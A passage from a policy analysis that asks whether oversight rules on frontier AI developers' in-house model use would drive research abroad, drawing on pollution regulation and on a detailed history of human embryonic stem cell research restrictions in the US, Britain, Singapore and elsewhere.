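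Frontier AI experiments can move far more easily than data centres or staff, so the average result for manufacturing understates the risk that experiments will move abroad. It is a better guide to existing data centres and to the large teams that work together in San Francisco. The scientists in Moretti and Wilson's study did move in response to taxes, but a tax reduces a researcher's own pay, while a rule on in-house use does not. Researchers might still leave if the rule made their work slower or duller, but nobody has estimated how strongly they would respond to that.

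Most of the evidence of high mobility comes from moves between American states, which are much easier than moves abroad. Among these studies, Hanna's 5.3% is the best estimate of how much American companies move abroad. Ederington, Levinson and Minier found that environmental rules affected trade with developing countries more than trade among rich countries, whose rules are usually more alike. Similarly, a developer could not escape strict rules by moving to a nearby country with equally strict ones.

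Investors barely reacted when the EU enacted the GDPR, but they reacted strongly two years later, when it took effect. Cropper and colleagues found job losses only after the Clean Air Act's rules became tougher and more precise. In both cases, investors and companies mostly seem to have waited for the burden to arrive, which counts somewhat against the fear that companies will leave because light rules might become heavy one day. But a venture investor can wait more easily than an AI developer, which must choose a data centre's site years before it needs the computing power.

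Greenstone suggested that companies might not bother to move to a county with clean air if that county could itself become regulated. An AI developer faces the same uncertainty if its new host country might copy American rules or give in when Washington restricts the supply of chips.

### Where the comparison breaks

The obvious difference is the number of companies. Greenstone had 1.75 million observations and still got an interval that ran from about 118,000 to more than a million jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the AI frontier to consist of five to ten American companies. Suppose an economist could compare five regulated developers with five unregulated ones, and that growth in research staff typically varies by 30 percentage points from one company to another. The standard error of the difference would be

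30 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 19 percentage points

so the 95% confidence interval would extend about 37 points in each direction. A rule that drove a tenth of all research abroad would be invisible. A federal law would make matters worse by leaving no unregulated American developers to compare. British or Chinese developers could stand in for them, but they have different access to chips and money, so parallel trends would be hard to believe.

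The pollution studies bear on the offshoring objection much more than on the competitive-disadvantage objection, because averages can miss what matters in a race. A loss of 3.4% of factory jobs roughly measures the harm, since a factory in Ohio doesn't become less valuable when one in Ontario opens slightly earlier. But if AI research speeds itself up, a small delay at the leading developer could matter far more than that developer's share of the industry suggests.

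The second objection depends little on whether research moves or stops. If a 75-day wait set an American developer back 25 days, the US lead would be at risk even if no research moved abroad. Moving the work abroad could even preserve the lead if the American company still controlled the results. The offshoring objection, however, applies only if the work continues somewhere the rule doesn't reach, where it would be as dangerous as before and harder to oversee.

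Statistics on American research alone wouldn't distinguish a company that moved its experiments abroad from one that just waited. A waiting period is supposed to reduce the use of new models in capabilities research, so such experiments should fall at home if companies comply. Figures for the same company's experiments abroad would help. If experiments in California fell by 100 a week, the company probably moved the work if those in Abu Dhabi rose by 100, and probably just waited if the number there stayed the same.

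## Case histories of restricted research

Rules on human embryonic stem cells are a closer match for rules on in-house AI use than pollution and privacy rules, which mostly affect what companies make and sell. The stem cell rules applied to the research itself, years before there was any product. Governments chose very different rules for the same science at about the same time. The United States limited federal funding, several other countries banned some or all of the work, Britain required a licence for each embryo study, and Singapore and California offered money. Scientists list their addresses on their papers, so researchers can trace where the work went.

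Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. Doctors hoped to use them to treat diseases such as Parkinson's and type 1 diabetes. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The research was very controversial because isolating the cells normally destroys the embryo.

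### A limit on federal money

Since the mid-1990s, Congress had forbidden federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so the company Geron paid for Thomson's work. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic medical research, said it would support work on cell lines made with private money. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The NIH invited applications, but in April 2001 it cancelled the meeting to review them while the new Bush administration reconsidered the policy.

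On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on any made later. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

Bush's policy limited federal funding for stem cell research but did not ban the work, which companies, charities and states could still pay for. It also gave the field its first clear route to federal funding. Scientists saw it as a restriction because they had expected more. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that Bush had said more than sixty cell lines would qualify, but only 21 did five years later. Scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made discoveries harder to turn into treatments. Researchers who used federal money for approved lines and private money for new ones also had to run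 two physically separate laboratories.

### How much American research fell behind

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy. They counted the later papers that cited them each year, separating those led from the United States from those led elsewhere. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but the policy did not affect it.

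Suppose American and foreign teams were level in both fields before the policy. A few years later each group publishes 300 papers a year on RNA interference, while on stem cells the Americans publish 180 and the foreigners 300. The American shortfall is

1 − (180/300) ÷ (300/300) = 40%

These numbers are invented. A shortfall does not mean an absolute decline, because American stem cell research may still have grown in the meantime.

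Furman and colleagues estimate that American output fell short of the expected level by about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007. The shortfall was largest in 2003, and by 2007 they could no longer distinguish American output from the expected level.

The policy can't explain most of the shortfall in 2001. Papers in this field appear roughly six months to a year after a project begins, so most 2001 papers came from work that started before Bush's August speech. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged researchers, and they accept that it may also have caused some of the shortfall in later years. Some stem cell scientists apparently held back before they knew what the rule would be, whereas companies facing pollution and privacy rules mostly seem to have responded only once the rules began to burden them.

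Foreign growth may also explain part of the gap. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their commitment to the field, partly to gain an advantage. If the American limit encouraged them, the estimate overstates how much work Americans lost. It would still correctly measure the change in America's relative position, which is what the competitive-disadvantage objection is about.

The result also depends on the comparison field. The American shortfall relative to other stem cell research, such as work on mouse or adult cells, was statistically significant only in 2002–2003. Furman and colleagues consider this a poor comparison because laboratories could easily switch from human embryonic cells to the others. But switching was also a response to the limit, since an American scientist who went back to mouse cells gave up the restricted work without relocating.

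### Who recovered, and how

The country's 25 leading research universities fell about 33% short on average and recovered almost completely, while other American institutions fell 46% short and recovered only in part. The difference probably came from private money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and kept this work separate from anything the government paid for. By 2006, the institute had received about $50 million from donors. State money arrived too late to start the recovery. New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, didn't do so until December 2005.

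Foreign partners helped too. The shortfall was largest for papers with only American authors, while papers with both American and foreign authors fell short in 2001 but not afterwards. An American could contribute to experiments on new cell lines in Israel or Britain without leaving her job. An AI developer would find this kind of partial move abroad harder, since it would have to share its most valuable methods with a foreign partner or build its own laboratory abroad.

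The small sums involved made the recovery easier. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, and private donors and companies seem to have provided about as much as public funders did. Frontier developers already pay for their own research, so a similar limit on federal money would hardly affect them. If a rule bound a company directly, the company could not avoid it by finding other funding.

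A temporary loss can matter to the competitive-disadvantage objection even if the field later recovers. If American teams would otherwise have done the same amount of work each year, losing 51% of it in 2001 and 59% in each of the next two years would add up to 1.7 years of lost work. This estimate is rough because part of the gap came from foreign growth, but it is well over the seven months by which Chinese AI models trail American ones on average. Nobody could win stem cell research outright by arriving first, so the United States could tolerate three slow years.

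### A study that found no loss

By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that the restrictions had no significant overall effect on American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. The United States produced 34% of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no decline in the American contribution over time, though it allowed for a short delay after 2001.

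The studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because most of the papers that Vakili and colleagues counted appeared after the recovery. Their total therefore gives almost no information about the earlier years. Only 42 of the papers, about 2%, appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. Even if American teams had written none of those, the country's overall share would have changed by less than a percentage point.

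The total also combines work that the policy restricted with work that it allowed. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, looked separately at the making of new cell lines, called derivation, which could not get federal money. According to Vakili and colleagues' summary, the American share of derivation research declined after 2001, while countries with flexible rules did more of it. From 2002 to 2005, those countries' share of derivation papers was 17.8% higher than their share of the whole field. Derivation made up less than a tenth of the papers, so the change hardly affected the total. A waiting period for AI could similarly move the restricted experiments abroad with little visible effect on total research.

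### Countries that banned the work

Vakili and colleagues also compared countries with different rules. They called a country "constrained" if its laws or prevailing norms held the research back, which typically meant that human embryonic stem cell research was illegal but other stem cell research was not.

| Country or group | Classification | Share of human embryonic stem cell papers, 1999–2010 | Share of other stem cell papers, 1999–2010 |
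|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal funding limit | 34% | 29% |
| Britain | Flexible | 8% | 6% |
| Israel | Flexible | 4% | 1% |
| Singapore | Flexible | 4% | 1% |
| China | Flexible | 6% | 11% |
| Germany | Constrained | 4% | 8% |
| Japan | Constrained | 4% | 9% |
| Italy | Constrained | 1% | 4% |
| All constrained countries | | 11% | 28% |
| All flexible countries | | 54% | 43% |

The constrained countries produced about two-fifths as many papers as expected from their share of other stem cell research. The classification is disputable, since Furman and colleagues list Japan among the more permissive countries. But the gap is even larger without Japan, with the constrained countries producing 7% of these papers and 19% of other stem cell research.

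These countries kept their usual place in other stem cell research and in RNA interference, so their biologists seem mostly to have stayed and worked on something else. Public opinion may explain part of the gap, because countries where people disliked embryo research enough to ban it would probably have done less of it anyway.

China's experience suggests that permissive rules alone are not enough to attract research. Its stem cell rules were flexible, yet its share of embryonic stem cell papers was about half its share of other stem cell papers. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies helped predict which countries scientists preferred, but that among researchers in the United States, China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

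### Did the scientists leave?

Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, surveyed American stem cell scientists in autumn 2005 and other biomedical researchers a few months later. Among laboratory heads, stem cell scientists were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have received a job offer in the past year and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). An estimated 12% had offers both at home and abroad, compared with fewer than 2% in the other fields.

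About 34% of the stem cell laboratory heads thought they would probably leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. After Levine adjusted for age, tenure and other differences, working in a state with restrictive stem cell laws raised a stem cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Permissive laws seemed to lower it, but not by a statistically significant amount.

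However, a job offer does not always lead to a move, and most researchers who leave an institution stay in the country. When Levine asked laboratory heads what would matter most in choosing a new job, 37% picked the strength of the collaborator network and only 15% picked state funding for stem cell research. Frontier AI researchers may similarly value the collaborator network in San Francisco.

The addresses on scientists' papers show where they moved between 1998 and 2008. Among human embryonic stem cell researchers who changed cities, the chance of going abroad rose in 2003 and soon fell back, but the rise was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Over the whole period, they moved abroad at about the same rate as other life scientists. Although the survey found a lot of interest in leaving, the papers show little sign that many researchers left.

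### California's $3 billion

In November 2004, Californians voted for Proposition 71, which committed the state to borrowing $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Opponents sued, and the first grants, worth $12.1 million, arrived only in April 2006.

Scientists began to respond before most of the money was available. By the time of Levine's survey, 34% of the job offers that stem cell scientists reported were in California, compared with 11% for other biomedical researchers. Of the embryonic stem cell researchers who moved between cities, about 5% went to California in 2003 and 12% in 2006. The share then fell to 7%, which was normal for life scientists. Researchers already in the state also became less likely to leave.

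Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* reports on a later study of the results. In 2012–2013, 42% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had an author in California, compared with 18% of papers on cancer. More than half of the Californian stem cell papers acknowledged state funding. Maryland and New York also funded the field, but only about 3% of their papers acknowledged state support, and neither state did better in stem cells than in comparable fields.

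California had advantages that Maryland and New York could not easily buy. Critics quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush* thought the state would probably have led in stem cell jobs even without Proposition 71. *State performance in pluripotent and adult stem cell research, 2009–2016* treats permissive state policy as only one of several possible reasons why California and four other states succeeded.

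California lost at least two recruits because Proposition 71 funding was delayed. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, geneticists at the National Cancer Institute, chose Singapore over Stanford University. They wrote that "we would have come [to Stanford] if the Proposition 71 money were in hand", according to California Healthline's *Scientists Concerned About Delays of Proposition 71 Funds Choose Singapore Lab*. Their planned research was legal in California, so they went abroad because of uncertainty about the money rather than a legal restriction.

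### Singapore's recruits

Singapore let scientists clone human embryos for research and grow them for up to 14 days, and in 2004 it passed a law against reproductive cloning. It had spent $4 billion on biotechnology and committed another $8 billion up to 2010, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Singapore draw for top stem cell researchers*. It had also recruited about fifty senior scientists, who came for generous pay and new laboratories as well as for its laws. Many of them, such as Judith Swain, a heart researcher from San Diego, did not work on embryos.

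Some of the best-known recruits soon left. Alan Colman, a British scientist who had helped to clone Dolly the sheep, ran Singapore's stem cell consortium until he accepted a post at King's College London for 2008. According to The Scientist's *Singapore loses star stem cell scientist*, he kept his title and some research in Singapore, but was the third leading scientist in six months to announce a departure. The other two, David and Birgitte Lane, went to Dundee. The World Bank had already criticised the country for relying too much on "footloose" scientists, according to Loo's *Singapore biotech drive loses star Dolly-creator scientist*.

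Singapore nevertheless gained a larger share of this field than of related ones. It published about 74 papers in twelve years, or 4% of the world's total. That is impressive for a city of a few million people, but it did not threaten the American position.

### Britain's licences

Britain's rules on human embryo research were among the most permissive of any country, but its supervision was among the strictest. Researchers could use embryos left over from fertility treatment and could also create embryos for research, but the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority had to license every study. According to *Consenting futures*, a team that made a new cell line had to deposit a sample in a national bank so that approved scientists in Britain and abroad could use it.

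In *Follow the Money*, a 2005 article on the politics of stem cell research, Austin Smith, who directed a stem cell institute in Edinburgh, said that getting approval could be laborious but had become considerably easier. He also worried that Europe's best people would go to California. Britain still ranked second in the world, and its share of embryonic stem cell papers was a third higher than its share of other stem cell papers.

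Roger Pedersen's move from the University of California at San Francisco to Britain in 2001 was the most famous American departure. According to Levine, he had decided to leave before Bush's policy existed, because political uncertainty threatened his research, though people often blamed the policy. Britain required a license for all embryo research, while the United States required none for privately funded work. Clear permission seems to have mattered more to Pedersen than light supervision, but one scientist's choice doesn't show how others would weigh the two.

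### The pattern by type of rule

| Case | Type of rule or incentive | What moved | How much, and for how long | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001–2009 | Funding limit | Some work, to foreign partners and privately funded laboratories; few people | Output 59% below expectation in 2002–2003; level by 2007 | Political uncertainty; growth abroad |
| Constrained countries | Mostly bans, full or partial | Apparently scientists' choice of topic more than their location | 11% of papers, against 28% in related research, 1999–2010 | Public opposition to embryo research |
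| Restrictive American states | Bans on some methods | Unknown; scientists said they were likelier to leave | 1.1 points on a ten-point scale in 2005 | States with little such research to begin with |
| Britain | Licence for every embryo study | Some leading scientists moved in | 8% of papers, against 6% in related research, 1999–2010 | Existing scientific strength |
| Singapore | Permissive law and large grants | About fifty senior scientists moved in, across biomedicine | Some left within a few years | Pay and facilities |
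| California | State grants | Researchers from other states | From 5% to 12% of movers between 2003 and 2006, then 7% | Existing lead in biotechnology |

Bans were associated with the largest and most lasting gaps. The funding limit did a lot of damage at first, but the richest universities found several ways around it. A field could be strong under licensing, even though an official could refuse any project. People moved mainly for money and colleagues.

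State bans on embryo research in the United States are weak evidence that restrictions don't drive scientists away. Louisiana banned destructive research on embryos altogether, but states with a strong record in the life sciences generally did not pass restrictive laws. Legislatures find it easier to ban research that hardly anyone in their state does, and such bans will drive out few scientists. California might still have lost laboratories if it had passed the same law.

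### Famous departures and quiet compliance

Newspapers reported that Pedersen, Copeland and Jenkins had gone abroad, and Time's *Stem Cell Central* called such recruits Singapore's "most prized trophies". Newspapers do not report on biologists who fill in the required forms and keep working in the United States. Cases collected from the press will therefore include many more departures than decisions to stay, even if staying is far more common.

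Suppose a rule affects 1,000 scientists, of whom 20 leave and 980 comply. If newspapers cover half the departures and one in 500 of the decisions to comply, a reader will find ten stories about scientists who left and two about scientists who stayed. The reader might conclude that five in six scientists left, when the true figure is one in 50.

Stories can also be wrong about why a scientist left. Pedersen's move came so close to Bush's speech that it looked like a response, and a scientist who leaves for better pay may blame the government because that reason is more flattering.

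Surveys reduce these problems but have their own. Levine wrote to 1,033 stem cell scientists and got usable answers from 365, and those with strong feelings about the policy may have been more willing to reply. He also included only people working with stem cells at American institutions, so the sample missed anyone who had already emigrated or given up on the field.

Counting departures can also understate a rule's effect, since it leaves out young scientists who never entered the field because of the rule. Nobody will write about them or survey them either. At a frontier AI developer, the equivalent would be an experiment that nobody proposed.

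Selection also affects which rules people study. Embryonic stem cells attracted this much attention because presidents and voters were fighting over them. Nobody would have much reason to write a paper about a minor reporting duty that researchers obeyed without complaint. The literature on restricted research therefore probably overrepresents rules that caused trouble, and it covers light oversight least.

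### Which cases resemble oversight of in-house AI

None of these governments relied on disclosure alone, so stem cell research offers no direct test of light oversight. The closest match is the American requirement to keep federally and privately funded work separate, which regulated how laboratories were organised rather than which experiments they could do. It was more burdensome than a risk assessment, because a university might have to equip a second laboratory. If few scientists emigrated under both that requirement and the funding limit, a duty to file reports seems unlikely to drive many abroad.

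But the requirement probably did slow some institutions down. Those least able to raise private money and build separate facilities were the slowest to recover. This fits the earlier estimate that fixed compliance costs weigh most on smaller developers.

The months before August 2001 were somewhat like a waiting period. Scientists had applied for federal money and could not get an answer, so some presumably put off their projects. But they did not know how long they would wait or what would follow. Amodei's proposed wait has a fixed initial length, so a developer could plan around it unless an agency extended it.

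The power to block in-house uses of AI has two counterparts in these case histories. The bans resemble a permanent order against a particular use of a model, and much less of the research took place in countries that imposed them. Britain's licences resemble a rule requiring developers to get approval before each new in-house use. Such a rule would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which would let developers start without permission.

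Britain's record is evidence against the claim that any official power to stop research will drive it abroad, but it is much weaker evidence that such a power would be harmless in AI. Laborious approvals delayed British biologists somewhat, but nobody expected their field to produce treatments for years. A frontier AI developer that waited months for each approval could lose much of its lead over Chinese rivals.
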